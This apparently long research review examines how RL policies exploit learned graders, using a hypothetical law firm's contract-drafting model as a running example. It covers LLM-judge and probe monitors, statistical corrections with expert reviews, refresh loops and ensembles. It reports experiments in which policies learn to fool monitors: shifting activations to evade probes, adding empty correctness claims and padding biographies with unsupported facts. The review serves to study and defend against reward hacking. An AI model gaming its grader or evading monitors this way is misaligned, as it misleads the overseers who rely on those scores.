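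The answers also misled judges that weren't used in training. In the first three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. With only three runs, each figure is uncertain by more than 15 points either way. The results still suggest that a firm can't rely on a second judge to catch what the first missed, at least when both are language models with the same instructions.

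### How hard a monitor should push

If a monitor adds too little to the reward, the policy can ignore it. If it adds too much, the easiest way to earn more may be to fool the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the balance in the first 20 steps, before any cheating had emerged, as

monitor's share = average size of the penalty / rest of the reward

The researchers varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging an answer, and how the penalty worked. Some runs subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for flagged answers, and others subtracted an amount proportional to the monitor's score. A third method, called screening, dropped flagged answers from the update without penalising them.

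Cheating became less common as the monitor's share rose, with a correlation of −0.65. Small penalties and monitors that rarely raised a flag did nothing to prevent it, which is the enforcement gap from the contract example. In those runs, the policy could cheat without evading the monitor because cheating still earned enough reward even with an occasional penalty.

But when the monitor was a probe, a larger share was also associated with a larger shift in activations, though more weakly. At the extreme, where the proportional penalty could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed. In these runs, the policy gave only wrong answers, which earned nothing from the tests but let it lower the probe's score.

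Screening entirely prevented the shift in activations. A penalty counts flagged answers against the policy and unflagged ones in its favour, so each flag gives the policy information about how to avoid the next, whereas screening drops flagged answers, which gives it much less. However, screening did nothing about cheating that the probe had missed from the start, and it did not help when used with the judge.

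### Easier problems

Task difficulty also mattered. The untrained policy solved about 20% of the standard coding problems. Wong and colleagues put together two easier sets of the same size, on which the untrained policy solved 38% and 49%.

Without a monitor, all the runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set. When the policy cheated on the easier problems, it started about 70 steps later on average and finished with an honest solution rate about four points higher. The benefit seemed to last, because doubling the length of the runs on the easy set changed little.

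The inequality above suggests one reason why this also helps a monitor. With random errors and a solution rate of 20%, a monitor must be right 90% of the time for honest work to earn more reward than cheating. At a solution rate of 49%, 75.5% is enough. Even without a monitor, a policy that often succeeds honestly is often rewarded for it, and may become good at the task before it finds the loophole.

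For the law firm, this means the model's incentive to invent a figure depends partly on how often honest drafts score well. If the grader gives low scores to contracts with a marked blank, an honest draft is unlikely to score well on any file with missing information. The firm could use more files with nothing missing early in training, or stop penalising blanks where the file lacks the information.

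### Applying the lessons to two more tasks

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues then lowered the monitors' threshold to flag more answers and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge and used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

On the medical task, the original judge somewhat reduced the policy's agreement with wrong suggestions, but the original probe had no effect. With the changes, both graders reduced it by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The changed probe also lowered medical accuracy by about one point, while the changed judge achieved the reduction without lowering accuracy.

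The biography task was harder. The table shows average scores between 0 and 1 on new biographies.

| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

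With no monitor, the policy filled its paragraphs with specific claims, most of which the reference article didn't support. The improved judge stopped this, but the policy's biographies were still less accurate than those of a policy trained without the loophole. The lower threshold and the improved judge were both essential. The improved probe made little difference, and easier problems and screening slightly weakened it.

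The total score would not have revealed the problem. With detail counted only once, the total for the policy with no monitor rose from 0.96 to 1.46, higher than the 1.25 it reached with the improved judge. Only the separate scores show that detail rose while truth fell. The same could happen with any rubric that adds up points for different qualities, including one for contracts.

All three tasks had a single loophole that the researchers knew about, and they used some labelled examples of it to set the judges' thresholds. A firm looking for faults it hasn't anticipated would have no such examples. The experiments also used only one small policy, and a larger one might find subtler ways around a monitor.

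### What accuracy before training didn't predict

The clearest comparison is between two of the judges in the coding task. Before training, Qwen3 235B judged 85.7% of answers correctly and GLM 5.1, a larger model, 85.2%. Each caught 67% of the cheating, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% for Qwen3 235B and 4.2% for GLM 5.1. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B, even though the figures from before training gave no reason to prefer GLM 5.1.

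Wong and colleagues tried four judges, and those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to lose less accuracy during training. The researchers acknowledge that four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judges reason before answering didn't reliably help, since it made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

Probes with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how many bad answers they miss. On the medical task, the original probe was right 62% of the time and the improved one 61%. The original caught only 18% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, while the improved one caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%. Choosing by overall accuracy would have favoured the original, but the improved probe was part of the set-up that worked. The researchers had also changed the problems and replaced penalties with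 screening, so the success wasn't due to the probe's threshold alone.

In the biography task, the improved probe caught 68% of made-up facts in its test data, but only about 30% of those that appeared once the policy had begun to exploit the reward. On the Lean proofs, the two-stage grader led the large classifier by less than five points before training. By step 250 it led by 22 points, with an accuracy of 81.7% against 59.6%.

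A grader's accuracy before training gave some indication of how well it would work. The least accurate of the three Lean graders also produced the worst policy, and among monitors with random errors, the more accurate ones worked better. But initial accuracy didn't predict which would work better among graders that started with similar accuracy. The false-acceptance rate early in training was a better warning sign. At step 25, the large classifier already accepted twice as many invalid proofs as the two-stage grader.

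The firm could measure this rate by having the lawyer read drafts from its throwaway copy. A severe failure would be easy to see. If false acceptances had risen from 10% to 74%, the grader would pass about 15 of 20 bad drafts instead of two. A smaller rise, like the two-stage grader's from 17.8% to 28.9%, is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing it, the lawyer would have to find about 220 bad drafts at each of the two stages. If a fifth of all drafts are bad, she would have to read about 1,100 drafts each time, more than she could read in her whole eight weeks.

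## Can reviewed episodes correct the grader's scores as well as train it?

So far, the firm has used the lawyer's reviews to train and test the grader, but it can also use them to correct the scores. It can weight her reviews as in the tax-audit experiment, where each audit also counted for similar returns that nobody checked. This is better than just replacing the grader's score with hers on every draft she reads, which at a review rate of 1% would leave 99 in 100 invented liability caps with the grader's score.

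### A score that is right on average

Write j for the grader's score, h for the expert's and q for the probability that the draft gets a review. The corrected score is

- j if the expert doesn't review the draft
- j + (h − j)/q if she does

Its average is the expert's score, however wrong the grader is:

average = (1 − q)j + q[j + (h − j)/q]

= j + (h − j) = h

For the invented cap, j = 1, h = 0 and q = 0.01. An unreviewed draft gets 1, and a reviewed one gets 1 − 100 = −99. The mean is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, as it should be. But the variance is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99, so the standard deviation is about 10.

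*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the division by q to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, and the use of predictions for the unreviewed cases to research from 1976. Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust because only the predictions or the selection probabilities need to be right, not both. The firm sets the probabilities itself, so the estimate is right on average however bad the grader's predictions are.

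The correction can't fix the expert's mistakes. If the lawyer overlooks half the invented caps she reads, drafts containing one get an average corrected score of 0.5. If she misreads a sound draft that the grader scored 1, that draft gets −99.

### Lowering the variance

The variance of a draft's corrected score is

(h − j)² × (1/q − 1)

The table shows it for a bad draft that the expert would score 0.

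| Grader's score | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 24.8 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

So the firm can improve the grader or review suspect drafts more often. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) recommends making q proportional to the size of the error the grader is likely to make. Suppose a tenth of the drafts have long annexes, and the grader passes or fails 16% of them wrongly, compared with 1% of the rest. The typical error is the square root of these rates, 0.4 and 0.1, so a draft with a long annex should be four times as likely to be reviewed. With 1,000 reviews, the lawyer would read about 3.1% of the drafts with long annexes and 0.8% of the others. This lowers the variance of the average corrected score by about a third.

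Active selection therefore works with the correction under the same conditions as in the tax audits. The firm must know every q, and none of them can be zero. A rule that sends the lawyer only the top-ranked drafts breaks the second condition. If the rule never picks the draft with the invented cap, that draft keeps its score of 1. The firm would have to pick drafts at random, with higher probabilities for those near the top of the ranking, and record the probabilities. The lawyer couldn't then swap a dull draft for a more interesting one. The probabilities can change as her verdicts come in, however. The estimate in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) remains unbiased at every sample size even though earlier labels influence which cases come next.

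Very small review probabilities are dangerous when the grader is wrong with high confidence. If the firm gave the invented cap a 0.01% chance of review because the grader's confidence was high, the variance would be 9,999. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed this problem with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval rating. Choosing respondents by the uncertainty of a poorly trained model gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. They propose blending the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on random selection when the uncertainty estimates are poor. In this test, the blend did better than either method alone. If the firm weighted the two equally, every draft would have at least a 0.5% chance of review, and an invented cap's variance could not exceed 199.

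### Measuring how good a policy is

The correction works best for estimating an average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it for data sets where a machine-learning model has predicted most of the values. When every draft has the same chance of review, the method takes the grader's average score over all drafts and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overrated the reviewed ones. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the grader, and a better grader makes them narrower.

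Suppose the lawyer would pass 80% of the 100,000 drafts, and she reviews a random 1,000. Using her verdicts alone, the estimated pass rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose a grader also scores every draft and agrees with her on 97% of them, wrongly passing 2% and wrongly failing 1%. Combining its scores with her verdicts reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. Achieving that with her verdicts alone would take about 5,000 reviews.

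A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it wrongly passes 15% of all drafts and wrongly fails another 10%, the standard error rises to about 1.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's scores a weight λ, chosen from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states the estimate as

λ × (grader's average on unreviewed drafts) + average of (h − λj) on reviewed drafts

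This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and at λ = 0 it does not use the grader's scores. For the poor grader, the best λ is about 0.16, which brings the error back to roughly what the reviews alone would give.

The firm must also avoid correcting a grader with the same reviews it was trained on. A grader that has memorised the lawyer's verdicts agrees with her on those drafts, so h − j is close to zero and there is almost no correction. Setting some reviews aside solves this but leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every review for both training and correction. The firm could divide its 1,000 reviews into ten batches, train ten graders, each without a different batch, and correct each grader with the batch left out of its training.

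In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) used this approach to evaluate self-driving and robot-arm policies. Real-world tests took the place of expert reviews, and a neural network predicted their results from cheaper data such as simulations. The method reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 38.4%, as much as running about 60% more real tests would. The policy doesn't change during such an evaluation, so every test adds information about the same quantity.

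### Why steering a policy is harder

Training needs a useful correction at every step, but a single step has too few drafts to estimate one precisely. Suppose a tenth of the drafts have an invented cap and the grader is right about everything else. It then overrates drafts by 0.10 on average. Over all 100,000 drafts, the corrected average has a standard error of only 0.01, so it is a good measurement. Over one training step of 512 drafts, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the 0.10 error being corrected.

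About 51 of those 512 drafts have an invented cap. In 60% of steps, the lawyer reads none of them, and training rewards inventing caps as it did before. In most of the other steps she reads one, and that draft's score of −99 dominates the update. The noise would average out if the policy changed very little between steps, but training would then take longer and use more drafts.

Adding more drafts scored only by the grader doesn't solve this. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an unbiased correction of this kind has a minimum variance that depends on the number of expert labels, unless the updates from the grader's labels and the expert's labels vary in perfect proportion.

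Rare exploits are harder still, because the lawyer's thousand reviews can easily include none of them. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples she might have drawn, but the firm has only one training run.

The guarantee also requires the update to be proportional to the score, as it is in REINFORCE. Common adjustments to rewards break the guarantee. For example, if the firm limits all rewards to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable, the reviewed cap gets −10 instead of −99, and the average score for a cap rises from 0 to 0.89.

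GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does similar damage, just as it weakens a large penalty. If half the drafts in a group of 16 contain an invented cap and the grader scores them above the honest ones, a reviewed cap's score of −99 shrinks to an advantage of about −3.9. On average, an invented cap still has an advantage of about +0.9, whereas the lawyer's own scores would give it −1.

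Frankel and colleagues also warn against mixing the two kinds of reward before normalising them. In their version, the expert scores whole groups. They normalise the expert's scores and the grader's scores separately, calculate an update from each, and then combine the updates. The firm's lawyer would therefore have to read complete groups, and she has time for only 62.

### Correcting preference labels

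Two methods apply the correction to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call theirs Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO). Its loss is

(average loss with AI labels) − (average of w × [loss with AI label − loss with human label] on human-labelled pairs)

The weight w adjusts for human-labelled pairs that came from a different model. If both sets came from the same model, w is 1.

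The main experiments imitated a bad AI annotator by reversing a random 40% of the labels in a set of comparisons, then added the original labels for 20% of the pairs. The original labels came from people for summaries and dialogue, but from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for film reviews. A further test on dialogue used a small language model as the AI annotator and a larger one in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, judged by language models or, for film reviews, by a sentiment classifier.

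| Task | Both kinds of label, uncorrected | DDPO | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between uncorrected training and full supervision on summaries and dialogue with randomly reversed labels, and about 60% with labels from the small model. The second figure is more relevant to the firm, because a policy can't learn to exploit random reversals. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on the reference labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.

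Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, include that comparison. They trained image generators on 5,000 pairs of images, of which 25% had human labels and a vision-language model labelled the rest. Their loss is the DDPO loss without the weight w, and they show that it amounts to changing the labels. An unreviewed pair keeps its AI label, and a reviewed pair gets

AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

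With 25% human labels, an AI label of 1 that a person would change to 0 becomes 1 − 4 = −3. With 1%, it would become −99, as in the contract example.

The table shows scores from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

| Image generator | Human labels only (25%) | With AI labels, uncorrected | With AI labels, DeDPO | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
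| SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |

DeDPO matched full human labelling with a quarter of the labels. On a second set of images the differences were much smaller, and for SD1.5 the uncorrected method scored slightly higher, 21.69 to 21.66.

One result suggests caution about differences this small. When Pham and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, for the AI labels, DeDPO still scored 21.90 with SD1.5. Labels no better than coin tosses contain almost no information about what people prefer, so the improvement over 21.76 must have another cause, possibly chance. Similarly, in Frankel and colleagues' work on reward models, their method reached 71% accuracy with labels from an untrained model, compared with 66% for human labels alone.

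Neither DDPO nor DeDPO tests a policy that keeps adapting to a grader. The responses and images are fixed before training starts, so the policy never produces new outputs that the AI annotator could misjudge.

### When the policy produces new work

Xia and colleagues' second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does use new responses. At each step, the policy writes responses, and an AI judge estimates how often they beat the starting policy's. The method then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, calculated from a fixed set of labelled pairs with more weight on responses that the current policy has become more likely to write.

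If the policy discovers a trick that appears in none of the labelled responses, the method cannot correct the grader's scores for it, because no weighting of those responses can show how the expert would judge it. The method also caps the weights to keep them from becoming extreme, but its theoretical guarantee assumes they never reach the cap. That assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the policy moves further from the labelled responses.

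DIPO's gains were smaller than DDPO's. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% without the correction and 85.3% with all the reference labels. An uncorrected method that trained on fixed data reached 73.1%. Giving the reference labels extra weight raised DIPO's result to 77.6%. One small language model both supplied the reference labels and judged the final summaries, so no human judgement was involved. Xia and colleagues compare the finished policies, so their results don't show whether the judge's errors became more common during training.

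Frankel and colleagues tested the correction in GRPO, where the policy also writes new answers at every step. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. An automatic answer check replaced the expert on 5% to 30% of the problems, and a reward model scored the rest. With their method, the model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training problems were labelled and 75.2% when 30% were. Scores were 1.5 to 2 points lower with an unbiased correction, and lower still with no correction or with training on the labelled problems alone.

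Their method did better than the unbiased correction by accepting some bias in return for less noise. It multiplies the expert's correction by

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the grader's bias in the update, n is the number of labelled groups, and S/n is the noise that more grader scores can't remove. When the grader seems accurate, a is close to 0 and training relies mostly on its scores, but a large bias moves a toward 1, where the full correction applies.

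This could be risky when exploits are rare. To estimate B, the method splits the labelled groups into two halves and measures how closely the grader's errors in one half match those in the other. An invented cap that the lawyer found in only one half would look like noise, so the method might reduce the correction just when the firm needs it. This risk follows from how the estimate works, but the mathematics experiment didn't test it. Accuracy on new problems also doesn't show whether the policy had started to exploit the reward model.

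Another way to reduce noise is to spread the correction over many episodes. Cai and colleagues had a language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They kept a running estimate of the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, updating it as the policy changed. They used this estimate to adjust the weights of accepted and rejected answers in the policy update, which worked better than the rechecks alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. But rechecking rejected answers doesn't catch the wrong answers that the checker accepts, which are the errors a policy exploits.

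The firm could have the lawyer recheck accepted drafts instead. If she found that 10% of them were bad, the firm could lower the score of every accepted draft by 0.1. That would correct the average without giving any draft a score of −99, but accepted drafts with an invented cap would lose the same 0.1 as those without one. The scores can make inventing a cap less rewarding only if the grader learns from her reviews which drafts contain an invented cap.

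## Do fresh reviews and cautious use of the grader keep exploitation down?

If the lawyer finds an invented liability cap halfway through training, the firm can use that draft to correct the grader before the policy writes many more. Doing this repeatedly is the refresh loop:

1. Take a sample of drafts from the current policy.
2. Have the lawyer review them.
3. Refit the grader with the new reviews.
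4. Train the policy against the new grader for a while, then return to step 1.

Collecting fresh reviews during training keeps the grader's examples close to what the policy writes now. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the start, the agent learned to repeat the same rally in Pong forever.

AI developers have used the loop for several years. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic used it in 2022 because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring responses to be reliable on them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds, each including DPO. Neither paper gives the share of outputs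 that people read in those projects, and developers may work differently now.

### How long an exploit goes unseen

Suppose an exploit appears in a share f of the drafts, and the lawyer reviews a random share a. The chance that a draft contains the exploit and also gets a review is af, so she first sees one after an average of

1 / (af)

drafts. This is the discovery delay. With f = 0.001 and a = 0.01, it is 100,000 drafts, which is the whole training run. There is also a 37% chance that she sees no example in that time.

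The formula assumes that the exploit stays equally rare, but training makes it more common if the grader rewards it. The table shows how this changes the delay when the policy writes 512 drafts per step.

| Growth of the exploit | Drafts until she can expect to have seen one | Share of drafts with the exploit by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Doubles every 20 steps | 30,000 | 0.8% |
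| Doubles every 5 steps | 12,000 | 2.8% |

Reviewers find the exploit sooner when it grows faster, but in all three cases the policy has written about 100 drafts with the exploit by then, and the grader has rewarded nearly all of them. The number of drafts written before discovery depends only on the review rate. If the grader needs ten reviewed examples to learn the pattern, the policy will have written about 1,000 drafts with the exploit by the time the grader has them.

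The lawyer's reading time adds to the delay. She reads about 125 drafts a week, and if training continues meanwhile, the policy keeps earning rewards for an exploit that already appears in the drafts waiting for her. The firm can avoid this by pausing training while she reads.

Targeted review can make the delay much shorter or much longer. If the exploit stays at 0.1% of drafts but always scores in the top tenth, and she reads only from that tenth, she reviews 10% of the drafts there and the delay falls to 10,000 drafts. If she instead reads the drafts on which the grader is least certain, and the grader is confident about this exploit, drafts containing it may have only a tenth of the average chance of review. The delay would then rise to a million drafts. If she splits her time equally between random drafts and the top tenth, the delay is about 18,000 drafts if the exploit scores in the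 top tenth and 200,000 if it doesn't.

### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues tested which versions of the loop work best. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of their graders had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human reviewers. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new grader and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very small KL penalty. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

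In the first round, the reference score dropped sharply and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive reference score even at high KL, and the grader's scores were closer to the reference model's. The gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained in every version.

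The researchers got the best results by pooling the comparisons from all the rounds. Using only the latest round's comparisons worked less well, as did drawing a total of 1,000 comparisons equally from every round. Pooling gave the fourth grader four times as many labels as the other methods, so its advantage probably came from the amount of data.

The version that used only the latest comparisons is the best evidence that fresh labels help. Its fourth grader was trained on no more comparisons than its first, but the policy trained against the fourth grader did not collapse as the first round's policy had.

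The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it exploited the grader again in the second round, and its average reference score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become less varied, which gave the new grader less to learn from. Starting from the average of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement, but it couldn't fix the runs with the worst exploitation.

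This suggests that the firm should restart the policy each time it refits the grader. A policy that has learned to invent liability caps may keep doing so even if the new grader penalises it. With restarts, each earlier round also serves as a trial run like the one Dandapanthula and colleagues used. But the firm must pay for the computation again each round and loses any useful skills the last policy had learned.

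The experiment used far more labels than the firm's lawyer can provide. One round of 1,000 comparisons would require reading 2,000 responses, twice as many as she can review in total. If she spread her thousand reviews over four rounds, each round would have 250 drafts, or 125 pairs.

The loop also may not settle down. Ideally, the firm would reach a grader that stays the same when it is refitted to the drafts of a policy trained against it. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a grader if a small change in the grader changes the policy's outputs only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy. Correcting how the grader scores liability caps could therefore lead the policy to a new exploit.

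### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to update the grader without new labels. They observe that even unlimited labels on the original policy's responses may not produce the best grader for a later policy. If a grader is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, fitting it to the old responses concentrates its errors on the kinds of response the original policy rarely produced.

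Their remedy gives more weight to the labelled pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write:

weight = [P(A) now / P(A) at the start] × [P(B) now / P(B) at the start]

P(A) and P(B) are the policy's probabilities of writing the two responses. If response A has become three times as likely and response B half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers divide training into two or three stages and refit the grader with new weights before each stage after the first. They also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the original policy.

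They tested this on summaries, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of human reviewers to label about 278,000 pairs. With three stages, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. A policy with 6.9 billion parameters beat them 79.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GRPO. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

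A separate comparison, with one run of each version, shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty, same grader | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, although it doesn't change the grader. The weights were also almost equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001 to keep rare pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million between two weights into 1.014. Higher powers, up to 0.03, worked no better. So although the method as a whole did well, these results are weak evidence that reweighting helps.

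As with DIPO, reweighting can't correct the grader's scores for an exploit that appears in none of the labelled responses.

### Collecting data when progress stops

A grader can also be refreshed when the policy stops improving, instead of on a fixed schedule. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025) trained a policy to steer a simulated unicycle to a target. The policy planned a series of movements, and a learned grader predicted the plan's reward without carrying it out. They trained the policy against the grader until the policy's true performance on a fixed set of validation tasks stopped improving. They then carried out a new batch of the policy's plans and added the plans and their true rewards to the grader's training data.

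The trigger makes sense because a policy that drifts towards plans the grader overrates will do badly when the system carries them out. The new batch then contains those plans. Across six reward functions, the policy generally incurred 50% to 85% less cost than one that only imitated the demonstrations. It also consistently beat a method that learned only from plans the system had carried out. But Pfrommer and colleagues didn't compare the trigger with a fixed schedule, so we don't know how much it contributed.

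The researchers wrote the rewards as formulas, so the system could easily check the policy after every pass through the data without human reviewers. The law firm would need the lawyer to review new drafts for each check, which could use up much of the budget the trigger was meant to save.

### Several graders instead of one

Between refreshes, the firm can make the policy's reward less dependent on any one grader's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble:

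- Take the mean.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the mean and subtract λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four of five graders give a draft with an invented cap 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1, while all five give an honest draft 0.7. The draft with the invented cap has the higher mean (0.74 to 0.70), but the honest draft scores higher if we use the lowest score (0.7 to 0.1) or the third rule with λ = 0.5 (0.70 to 0.69). If the fifth grader also gave the draft with the invented cap 0.9, that draft would win under all three rules.

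The researchers fitted five graders to the same labels, with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model again supplied the labels in place of people, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. When the ensemble only picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the second and third rules prevented any visible exploitation. Under PPO, they reduced exploitation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single grader needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

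Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with graders fitted to human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five graders from each model. This let them compare ensembles whose graders all came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose graders each came from a different one.

Ensembles of differently pretrained graders worked better than ensembles of graders from the same model. When graders chose the best of many summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 90% of the time with differently pretrained graders, 87.3% with graders from the same model, and 85.3% with a single grader. The differently pretrained ensembles also showed the fewest signs of exploitation under reinforcement learning.

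Ensembles still didn't stop exploitation. About 8% of the responses in the human preference data for a chatbot contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When training rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every grader in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so combining the scores didn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that graders tend to score close calls differently but can make the same mistake on responses far from their training data.

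Using models from different developers may not be enough either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The same model graded the answers by responding to "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the right answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty claims that the answer had to be correct.

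The researchers then averaged the scores of four models from different developers, including the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had learned phrases that got high scores from most of the graders.

Fitting small graders to different labels didn't help much. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the graders from all the rounds together were no better than the latest one alone. But with graders of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

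### Discounting doubtful scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) extends this approach to disagreement among people. The method reduces the reward when an ensemble's estimates of an action's value differ or when annotators disagree about how good the action is. In simulated tasks, with programs in place of human annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation.

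The method assumes that the reward's error can be large only where uncertainty is high. It would therefore discount an invented cap that the graders disagree about, but not one that they all score 0.98. The method could also discourage acceptable work. If half of all lawyers would accept a promise of "reasonable efforts", the discount would teach the policy to avoid the phrase, even for clients who would be happy with it.

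### Reliable answers for 1% of the problems

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the grader the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training run when the grader had answers to 10% of the problems, and accuracy declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

They suggest that a few reliable cases anchor the grader's judgments of what is correct. The size of the rewards may also help explain why so few were enough. If an empty phrase raises the grader's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by about 0.10. A grader given the right answer might assign a wrong one a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2. Even if that happens on only 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by about 0.09, nearly as much as the phrase adds. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard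 deviation, so a large penalty kept its full size.

The lawyer could imitate this set-up by reviewing all 16 drafts in each of 62 groups (1% of the groups). This could discourage a common exploit, because the policy would sometimes lose a lot by using it. But she would see an exploit that occurs in one draft in a thousand only about once in the 992 drafts she reads. The exploit in the mathematics experiment was much more common, having spread widely enough to ruin the policy's accuracy.

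### Stopping on the lawyer's verdict

The firm could also stop training when the quality of the work starts to fall. The grader's own score can't show when that happens, so the firm would save copies of the policy at intervals, have the lawyer review drafts from each, and keep the copy that did best in those reviews.

These checks take a lot of reviews. She would need to read about 290 drafts from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 70%. Her thousand reviews would cover three copies and leave few for fitting the grader. The firm could save some effort by also training the grader on the reviews from each check, as long as the next check used new drafts.

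Stopping early also doesn't correct the grader. Rentschler and Roberts found that it could avoid the collapse in accuracy but left a weakness that any later training could exploit. Stopping early can miss rare faults too. If 1% of drafts contain an invented cap, the pass rate falls by only one percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

### A grader kept out of training

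A second grader can help detect exploitation without taking up much of the lawyer's time. It scores the policy's drafts, but its scores never enter the reward. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the second grader's level off or fall, the policy may be exploiting the training grader.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers used such a check in 2022. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy with rewards from one model and evaluated it with the other. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

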